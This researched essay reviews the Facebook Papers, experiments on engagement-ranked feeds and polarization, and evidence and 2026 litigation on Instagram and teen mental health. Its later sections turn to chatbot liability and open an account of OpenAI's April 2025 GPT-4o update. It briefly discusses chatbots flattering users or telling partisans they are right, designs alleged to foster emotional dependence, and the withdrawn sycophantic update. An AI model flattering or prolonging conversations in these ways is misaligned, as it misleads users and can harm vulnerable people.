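All this became known through Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in May 2021. She copied a large body of internal research and gave it to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing articles in mid-September, including one about leaked slides on Instagram and teenage girls. TheWrap's *Facebook Whistleblower Is Ex-Product Manager* reported that she also filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. She revealed her identity on *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to Congress the same month. Her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies of the documents, which 17 news organizations then obtained. The following year, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published 37 of the documents in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, leaving out two notes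 on the MSI formula because they contained sensitive information.

Haugen told CBS News that "the incentives are misaligned", because Facebook makes more money when people consume more and anger keeps them interacting. She did not accuse her former colleagues of malice, but she said the company knew that people would spend less time on the site and click on fewer advertisements if the algorithm were safer. Her claim fits Zuckerberg's answer on reshares but not the 2020 change to the reactions, which made feeds safer with no measured drop in activity.

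Facebook, which soon renamed itself Meta, disputed the Journal's account. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of attributing false motives to the company's leaders. The company's complaint that the material was selective has some merit, because Haugen chose what to copy and reporters chose what to quote. A memo by one worried employee is also not a company finding. But selection matters little for the point values, the dates of the cuts and Stepanov's notes, and Facebook confirmed that the weight of the angry reaction was still zero.

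The company also pointed out that it had made the change knowing that people would spend less time on Facebook. But it was still optimizing for engagement, because it was trying to reverse the decline in comments and posts and to keep people coming back each day.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions" and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The company added that polarization had not risen everywhere Facebook was popular. Both points count against blaming Facebook for polarization in general, but the claim in the memos was narrower, that the ranking spread angry and false posts and encouraged parties to write more negative ones. That claim does not establish that people who read those posts came to dislike their opponents more, which researchers have since tested by experiment.

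## Experiments on ranked feeds and political hostility

Academic researchers have tested on several platforms whether ranked feeds make people dislike their political opponents, and their results seem to conflict until one separates three claims:

- engagement ranking shows people more hostile political posts than they would otherwise see;
- seeing such posts makes people more hostile to the other side;
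- ranking explains why a whole country has become more polarized.

Most of the experiments measure affective polarization, which is dislike of people in the opposing political camp rather than disagreement over policy. They usually use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a party from 0 to 100 degrees.

### What ranking adds to a feed

To measure what ranking changes, researchers need to know what the same person would have seen without it. Twitter made this fairly easy, because users could choose between a ranked timeline and a chronological one. For their audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants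 then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order.

The audit expresses each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied among themselves.

| Outcome | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
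| Reader's feelings about their political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If anger scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of chronological ones. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets, so they do not depend on partisans misreading their opponents. Ranking also made readers slightly happier, by 0.12 standard deviations.

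Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the ranked timeline, so their engagement was a poor guide to which political tweets they said they wanted.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline of the tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The simulation chose from only about twenty tweets per person, which may have included few civil ones from opponents. Still, the result suggests that replacing engagement with stated preferences could make a feed more pleasant but more one-sided.

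*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the mismatch. The researchers surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared each person's "For You" feed with posts from accounts they followed. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed. People often engage with posts because they disagree with them, as Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) explains, and the algorithm counts this engagement as a sign of interest in similar posts. Epstein added in 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) that the algorithm gives some kinds of engagement more weight than others. This fits the formula Twitter published in 2023, in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a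 like.

Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for social media* describes an experiment on the social network Bluesky that gives further support. Brady and colleagues gave each of 2,000 Republicans and Democrats one of three feeds that the researchers had built. Over two months around the 2024 election, the engagement-based feed increased both political content and moral outrage. The researchers knew exactly what their software was optimizing, whereas auditors of X have to study its ranking without that knowledge.

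There is good evidence that engagement ranking can raise hostility in a feed, at least on Twitter and Bluesky. It may do so partly by promoting politics in general. In a later experiment on X, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but the most hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Promoting politics can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Twitter audit found the largest difference in anger when it compared only political tweets.

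### Turning the ranking off and on

The best-known experiment on whether feed ranking affects political attitudes ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) moved a random group of consenting users to chronological feeds and compared them with users who kept the normal ranking. Users with chronological feeds spent less time on both platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, the change had no detectable effect on affective polarization or other political attitudes.

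Related experiments from the same collaboration with Meta showed people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts, which had worried Facebook's integrity teams most. These changes did not affect attitudes either. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the results showed the limits of trying to depolarize people by adjusting their feeds.

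During the chronological-feed experiment, Facebook temporarily changed its ranking after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) showed that these emergency measures reduced misinformation in the control group, whose members still had the ranked feed. The experiment therefore partly compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less misinformation than usual, so it is not good evidence that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation.

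The criticism is weaker against the finding on attitudes, because Bagchi and colleagues examined what people saw and did not show that anyone's attitudes would have changed in a normal period. But if the emergency measures also removed hostile posts, turning off the ordinary ranking would have changed people's feeds more than the experiment could show.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) points to a different problem, that turning off a ranked feed may not undo its existing effects. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American X users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological, so the researchers could study the switch in both directions.

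Turning the ranking on changed some political views. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those moved to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33.4% to 40.9%. Turning the ranking off had no comparable effect in the other direction.

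The likely reason is that people kept following accounts the ranked feed had introduced them to. About 11.7% of those who switched to it followed conservative accounts afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Even in chronological order, the switchers' feeds would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Someone who leaves a ranked feed therefore still sees posts from accounts they followed because of it, which may help explain why the Meta experiment found no effect.

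This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had already chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in personality, for instance in how much they want to control what they see. The researchers could adjust for characteristics such as age and education, but not for these personality differences.

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization in either direction. The ranking seems to have changed people's opinions on particular issues without making them dislike the other party more.

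### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's ranking and moved only the hostile posts. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that sent each feed to the researchers' server before displaying it. A language model checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. It flagged posts with at least four of these features, which made up about 10.6% of the average feed.

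After three days with normal feeds, participants spent a week in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them. They were 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the other, the extension added flagged posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Warmth fell by 2.48 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 4.79). The researchers equate these changes with roughly three years of the long-term rise in American partisan animosity.

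Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few were likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The two experiments also moved feelings in opposite directions, which is reassuring. But increasing the number of hostile posts by a quarter had about as much effect as removing nine-tenths of them, which is odd. The added posts may have had an unusually strong effect because they all favoured the reader's side, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare.

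People also reported less anger and sadness in short in-feed surveys when the feed contained fewer hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues no longer found a significant difference in these emotions in the survey at the end of the study. The Twitter audit asked people how they felt straight after each tweet, so some of the effects it measured probably fade too.

A larger experiment tested whether changes to a feed matter over months. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Participants kept their normal feeds or got one of five alternatives:

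- posts and comments reordered to favour qualities such as compassion and curiosity;
- the same reordering, but with insults and outrage pushed down;
- political posts replaced by ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- political posts replaced by ones that both average Republicans and average Democrats were likely to value;
- extra news from credible sources with a range of political views.

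Taken together, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. A broader index of affective polarization fell by a very small amount, about 0.03 standard deviations. Only the feed that also pushed down insults and the one that added news had statistically significant effects on polarization on their own. The alternatives had no detectable effect on empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly fewer positive experiences.

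The team had registered ten main outcomes in advance, so one result just past the usual significance threshold would be modest evidence on its own. Agreement with the earlier experiment on X makes it more convincing. But if hostile posts had a cumulative effect, one might expect a much larger result after months than after a week. The effect may level off quickly, though the two experiments changed feeds in different ways and neither extension worked on phones.

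The alternative feeds reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. A less hostile feed therefore does not always reduce engagement.

A feed can also change what people believe about others without changing how they themselves behave. On Bluesky, users with the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). In *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, by contrast, participants who overestimated the frequency of moralized, emotional posts said they intended to post more of them. The Bluesky result is better evidence about behaviour because it is based on what people did over two months,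 not on what they said they would do.

### Why the results differ

The four experiments on attitudes measured different things, and their results are compatible.

| Experiment | Platform | Change to the feed | Duration | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | Ranking off | 3 months | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Ranking on or off | 7 weeks | No detectable change |
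| Piccardi and colleagues | X | Hostile posts moved down or up | 1 week | About 2 degrees less or more |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit, X | Five alternative feeds | Up to 6 months | Gap about 1.5 degrees smaller |

The two experiments that switched people between ranked and chronological feeds found no change in affective polarization, while the two that targeted particular kinds of post found a small change. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but increased political content, and these changes may have had opposite effects on how people felt about their political opponents.

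Removing nine-tenths of hostile posts is a much bigger change than replacing one ordinary feed with another. The X experiment shows that hostile posts can affect people, but its two-degree effect is therefore not an estimate of what engagement ranking does to the average user.

The experiments also took place under different conditions. Facebook and Instagram users had spent years with ranked feeds before the researchers turned the ranking off. X in 2023 had a new owner and a feed that favoured conservative posts. The two reranking experiments took place around the 2024 election, when partisan feelings were probably stronger than usual. None of these results should therefore be treated as the effect of ranking algorithms in general.

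### From one person's feed to a whole country

Like Facebook's A/B tests, these experiments miss any effect that ranking also has on the control group, so they cannot show how far it has polarized a society. A simple model shows how much they could miss. Suppose that person $i$'s hostility towards the other party is

$$A_i = a + b\,r_i + c\,R$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if that person has a ranked feed and 0 if not, and $R$ is the share of the population with ranked feeds. The starting level is $a$, the direct effect of a person's own feed is $b$, and the effect of everyone else's feeds is $c$.

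An experiment that alters a few thousand feeds barely changes $R$, so comparing its two groups gives $b$. Introducing ranking to an entire country would change hostility by $b+c$. If $b$ were half a degree and $c$ were five degrees, ranking would add 5.5 degrees of hostility, but the experiment would measure half a degree, just as it would if $c$ were zero.

The spillover, $c$, could come from the parties that told Facebook they had begun posting more attacks, from journalists covering online quarrels, and from friends repeating what they had read. Spillovers might also reduce hostility, for instance if hostile politicians put voters off.

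Stray and colleagues expect that their alternative feeds would reduce polarization more if platforms adopted them for everyone, partly because creators would have a reason to write different posts. This prediction is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of a large spillover, and someone who blames ranking for national polarization still has to show that one exists.

The direct effects look too small to explain much of the national trend. In the United States, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, or 12 degrees in twenty years. The 1.5-degree change from the alternative feeds is about an eighth of that. Much of the growth also came before ranked feeds, since Twitter introduced its ranking only in 2016. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024)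 lists the idea that social media is a primary cause of polarization among three common misperceptions that conflict with much of the evidence.

Studies that pay people to leave a platform cannot isolate the effect of its ranking. One such study found that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization, as Gauthier and colleagues note, but the people who left lost everything on Facebook, including friends' posts and political groups. They also continued to live among people who stayed. A better test would change the ranking for whole regions at different times and compare them, which would need a platform's cooperation.

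### Which claims could apply to chatbots

The best-supported of the three claims, that ranking shows people more hostile posts, does not directly apply to a chatbot with no posts to rank, but training can still favour some kinds of political answer over others. If a company trained a model on users' approval, the closest parallel in these studies is the simulated timeline of tweets that people said they wanted. That timeline was less angry than the ranked one, but it left out opponents' tweets and kept tweets attacking them. A chatbot trained this way might tell people on each side that they are right, although none of these experiments tested that.

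The claim that hostile text changes attitudes is more likely to apply to chatbots, because it does not depend on how the text reached the reader. A chatbot that readily joined in a user's contempt for the other party could plausibly reinforce it. The effect might be weaker than in a feed, where hostile posts also suggest that many other people feel the same way. Or it might be stronger, because the chatbot would be responding to the user's own views.

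The claim about national polarization is the hardest to apply to chatbots. Political parties and publishers adapt their posts to a feed's ranking, and chatbots lack this important source of spillover. People can still repeat what a chatbot told them, but a randomized experiment would probably capture more of a chatbot's total effect than of a feed's.

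## Instagram, teenagers and Meta's internal research

Depression and poor body image affect individuals, so their causes should be easier to isolate than those of national polarization. Researchers still disagree about how much social media contributes to them, and in 2026 American juries and judges began ruling on the question.

### The slides on body image

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported on Instagram's internal research, using documents that Frances Haugen had copied. The most famous figure came from a slide where staff had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. According to another slide, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

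Pratiti Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, responded to the article in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021). The company also released two of the slide decks with its own notes. Staff had surveyed Instagram users, randomly assigning each person to one of six questions and then to a more detailed set. As a result, fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries answered the questions about body image, according to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*.

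Facebook also objected to the denominator of the one-in-three figure, which included only girls who had already said they struggled with body image, as PhoneArena's *Facebook fires back after statistics show Instagram is toxic to teens* reported. On 11 of the slide's 12 issues, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than worse.

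The objection about the denominator is correct. If half of all girls struggled with body image, one in three of those would be one in six of all girls. The small sample matters less. With 150 respondents, sampling error alone means a figure of 32% could be anywhere from about 24% to 40%, which is imprecise but still a lot of girls. According to the title of another slide, quoted in Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health*, one in five teenagers overall said that Instagram made them feel worse about themselves.

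The bigger weakness is that the surveys asked teenagers to judge what caused their own feelings. A girl might blame Instagram for unhappiness she would have felt anyway, or not notice an effect it did have. Facebook acknowledged in its notes that it had surveyed only Instagram users and that its methods were not suitable for studying causality. The reliance on teenagers' own judgment also undermines Facebook's defence, because the girls who said Instagram made things better could have been wrong about the cause too.

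Facebook had better evidence about the effect of hiding like counts. In November 2019 it introduced "Project Daisy", which hid them to reduce teenagers' stress, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI)*. When staff tested it, they saw no change in overall measures of wellbeing, The Wall Street Journal reported. The company later made hiding the counts optional.

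Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters in May 2021 that the app's effect on teenagers' wellbeing was probably "quite small". After the leak, he said that some of the problems might not be widespread but could have a huge impact on the people affected. Both statements can be true, and much of the scientific dispute is about how to interpret a small average effect.

### How strong the association is

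The psychologists Jean Twenge (*iGen*, 2017) and Jonathan Haidt (*The Anxious Generation*, 2024) argue that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health since the early 2010s. In a US government survey, the share of adolescents with a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 8% in 2010 to about 21% in 2021. Twenge and Haidt point out that the rise began as smartphones spread, that several other countries saw similar increases, and that girls, who use social media more than boys, fared worse.

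*The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 American and British adolescents. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. The association was negative, but about as small as the one between wellbeing and regularly eating potatoes.

Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) replied in *Specification Curve Analysis Shows That Social Media Use Is Linked to Poor Mental Health* that this average combined girls with boys and social media with television. When they looked only at girls and social media, the standardized association with poor mental health was between about 0.11 and 0.24.

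Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so a correlation of about 0.06 explains 0.4%, and one of 0.20 explains 4%. Converting these small percentages to rates of depression can give a quite different impression of their size. The table below assumes that use and depression follow bell curves and that 15% of all teenagers are depressed. It defines light and heavy users as those one standard deviation below and above average use.

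| | Correlation 0.06 | Correlation 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.4% | 4% |
| Light users who are depressed | 13.5% | 10% |
| Heavy users who are depressed | 16.5% | 20% |

The correlation Twenge and Haidt prefer would mean that heavy users are about twice as likely as light users to be depressed. If social media caused the whole difference, that would be a serious public health problem.

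Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature* in 2024, doubts that social media caused the rise in teenage mental illness. She argued that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects but found small ones, none or mixed results, and that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more or differently. *Social Media's Enduring Effect on Adolescent Life Satisfaction* (Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski, 2019) followed 12,672 British adolescents. When a teenager's social media use changed, their life satisfaction changed very little, and the small links between the two ran in both directions.

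Haidt's best answer is that comparing individuals misses a collective effect. If everyone's friends move their social lives online, a girl who stays off Instagram may be lonely too, and so look no better off than its users. Spillover in the polarization experiments raises the same problem, and both effects need separate evidence.

The national trend can't provide this evidence, because too much else changed at the same time. The trend has also reversed. Meta points out that the share of adolescents with a major depressive episode fell to 15.4% in 2024 while their use of social media stayed the same or rose. This weakens the argument from timing that social media is to blame, but it is equally weak evidence that the platforms are harmless.

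### Facebook's arrival at colleges and experiments with quitting

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, found a way to study a whole community getting social media at once. Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and spread to other American colleges in stages. The researchers combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with a national survey of students' health, and compared colleges that had just got Facebook with colleges that were still waiting:

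$$\text{effect} = (\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{with Facebook}} - (\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{still waiting}}$$

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected students everywhere, such as a recession. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. Facebook reached selective colleges first, but the researchers found no sign that mental health there was already worsening relative to other colleges.

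Facebook's arrival worsened students' scores on an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly 22% of the estimated effect of losing a job. Reports of severe depression rose by about 7% and reports of anxiety disorders by about 20%. The most likely explanation was that students compared themselves unfavourably with their peers.

This study is probably the best published evidence that a social network can harm young people's mental health. But Facebook launched its News Feed only in September 2006, when the college rollout was essentially over. The harm therefore came mostly from a site with profiles, photos and friends but no feed ranked for engagement, so the study provides little evidence about what ranking adds to that harm.

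Other researchers have paid people to stop using social media temporarily. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had American adults deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. A much larger experiment with Meta in 2020 compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who deactivated them for only the first week. Allcott and colleagues published it in 2025 as *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*.

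| Study | Change | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues | Facebook arrives at a college | 0.085 worse |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2018 experiment | Four weeks off Facebook | 0.09 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 experiment | Six weeks off Facebook | 0.060 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 experiment | Six weeks off Instagram | 0.041 better |

An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and an improvement of 0.041 would move them to about the 52nd. In the 2020 experiment, the Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25. That fits the concern about girls, but the result was exploratory and the participants were all adults.

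Not every experiment finds a benefit. Ferguson (2024) combined 27 of them in *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health?* and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch objected that he had mixed very short experiments, in which people may miss the app, with longer ones that tended to show improvement. The objection is reasonable, but regrouping studies after seeing their results makes it easier to find a favourable pattern.

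People who quit also know that they have quit, so those who expect to feel better may report that they do. As in the polarization research, quitting removes the whole platform, not just its ranking.

### Project Mercury

Meta ran a similar experiment, "Project Mercury", with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 but did not publish it. School districts suing the company described the study in court filings, which Reuters reported on in November 2025. According to the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project and told staff that negative media coverage of the company had tainted the results.

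Some employees disagreed. One wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another worried that, by keeping quiet, Meta would look like the tobacco companies that hid what they knew about cigarettes. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed and accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively.

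Meta's scientific objection is plausible because participants' expectations could produce this result. The result is also in the same direction as those of the published experiments, so Project Mercury would not have changed the overall evidence much. Reuters reported no effect sizes, and the study tested a week off Facebook, not teenagers' use of Instagram. The study matters more for what it shows about Meta's disclosures. If Meta doubted its method, it could have run a better experiment, but according to the filings, it stopped instead.

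The record may still grow, because in November 2026 plaintiffs asked a federal judge to sanction Meta for improperly withholding tens of thousands of documents (Clough, 2026, *Meta's 'Privilege Abuse' Warrants Sanctions, MDL Judge Told*).

### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

The first of these cases to reach a verdict was in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known in court as Kaley or KGM, testified that she was hooked on YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that by 13 she had depression and body dysmorphic disorder and was harming herself. On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*).

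The jury awarded $3 million in compensation. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, as Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reported. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube followed within days.

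New Mexico won larger sums in its own courts. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety. In August a judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million for creating a public nuisance, as The Korea Times' *US court rules Meta, tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026) reported. That case also concerned child predators, not only compulsive use. Meta received a separate $25 billion penalty in New Mexico in October for misleading Facebook users about privacy and hate speech, and said it would appeal that too, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

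The largest case settled before a verdict. A federal trial on behalf of 29 states opened in Oakland on 18 August, and eight days later Meta agreed to pay nearly every state a share of up to $18 billion over ten years. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the deal needed court approval. Hindustan Times' *Meta's $18 billion settlement to close US lawsuit* reported that $12.7 billion was guaranteed and the rest depended on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms. Even the full amount would average $1.8 billion a year, about 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

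The changes to the product may matter more. Users under 18 will get a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta will also stop showing like counts on minors' posts and offer them a feed without personalized ranking. Project Daisy gives little reason to expect much from hiding like counts. The time limits directly restrict time spent on the app, which engagement optimization tries to increase. The daily limit would drop to one hour if Meta's main rivals agreed to similar steps.

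Most of the other test cases have also ended early. A second Los Angeles trial ended when Meta settled with two teenagers in October and Snap did the same in November. CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* reported that the next two teenagers chosen after Kaley had settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen for trial had settled with all the companies. Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, cites Bloomberg's unnamed sources for the settlement amounts and reports that about 9,800 injury cases are still pending.

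The Los Angeles jury answered a narrower question than the one researchers are debating. It had to decide whether the companies' negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor in one woman's harm. In California, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the main cause. Nine of the twelve jurors had to agree, and Madhyamam's *Jury holds Meta, YouTube liable for addictive designs harming teen user* reports that ten did.

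The jury could be right about Kaley even if the average effect of social media is tiny. If leaving Instagram improved the mental health of 2% of users by two standard deviations and did nothing for everyone else, the average improvement would be 0.04 standard deviations, almost exactly what the 2020 experiment found. The average would be the same if every user improved by 0.04, but then Instagram would be a trivial factor in anyone's depression. One verdict can't show which case is closer to the truth for teenagers in general. The jury's finding also didn't separate the effect of ranking from that of autoplay, endless scrolling or other design features. The settlements are even weaker evidence, since a company may pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

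### Suing over design instead of posts

For years, companies could usually defeat such lawsuits early by invoking Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a girl sued Instagram because other users' photos made her hate her body, the company could reply that it had not made the photos.

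Kaley's lawyers focused on features that Meta and YouTube had built, such as infinite scroll and autoplay. They argued that these features caused compulsive use regardless of what the posts contained, and that the companies had failed to warn people about the risk. During the trial, the companies repeatedly objected that the questioning had moved from the features to content.

The line between design and content is hard to draw because a feed's design can encourage compulsive scrolling only if the feed has content. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge overseeing the federal cases, ruled feature by feature in November 2023. She allowed design claims about weak parental controls, poor age checks and obstacles to deleting an account. But she held that Section 230 barred claims that the platforms were defective because they had endless feeds, no default time limits or algorithms that promoted addictive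 engagement. In her view, those were decisions about how to publish other people's posts.

In federal court, the plaintiffs could not claim that engagement ranking itself was a design defect, but they could still argue that the companies should have warned users about it. The judge allowed that claim "for now", Hamit (2026) reported in *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits*. The states then obtained default time limits and an alternative to the ranked feed in their settlement.

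In April 2026, Massachusetts' highest court held that Section 230 did not bar the state's lawsuit against Meta, because the alleged harm came from Instagram's design rather than from what users posted, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026).

In August, a federal appeals court declined to settle the matter for western states. In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), three judges held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not give a company immunity from being sued, so Meta had to wait for a final judgment before it could appeal. EFF, a digital rights group, called the result absurd and contrary to the statute's text and purpose. Its concern has some merit, since the cost of defending a lawsuit can push a company to settle even if it would eventually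 win. The court did not decide which features Section 230 protects, so an appeal could still overturn a verdict based on infinite scroll or autoplay.

### How courts have treated chatbots

Section 230 is a weaker defence for a chatbot company than for Instagram. The law covers information from "another" provider, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. Instagram's users take its photos, but a chatbot company's own model writes the replies. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect text written by AI. A company might still invoke the law when a chatbot merely repeats a web page or the user's own words.

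The leading early case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to fictional characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that they had designed the app to make children emotionally dependent on it and had failed to warn parents.

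Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case under the First Amendment rather than Section 230, arguing that users have a right to receive the characters' words, just as they have a right to read a novel or play a video game. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also ruled that the Character.AI app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims, but only where they arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. She let most of the case proceed, including claims against Google.

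Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, without disclosing the terms. There was no trial on whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her ruling does not bind other judges, though plaintiffs in later cases can cite it. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son's suicide, also alleging that defective design and missing warnings contributed to his death. OpenAI denies responsibility.

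The New Mexico judge limited minors' use of Meta's social media to 90 hours a month and restricted the company's AI chatbots in the same order, according to Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026).

Conway's distinction between defects and ideas works well enough for a missing age check, but it would be harder to apply to a claim that a company had trained its chatbot to keep people talking. A lawyer can challenge Instagram's infinite scroll without mentioning any post. A chatbot may prolong a conversation through the wording of its replies, so the same sentence could be both evidence of a defective product and speech protected by the First Amendment.

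## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. Seven months later, the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added employees' descriptions of how the company had picked that version. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff.

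### Choosing a version called HH

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI launched it in May 2024 and released five major updates within a year. For each update, engineers trained the model further and combined many small adjustments they had tested separately. In April 2025, these included changes to how the model used people's feedback and its memory of earlier conversations, and to how recent its data was.

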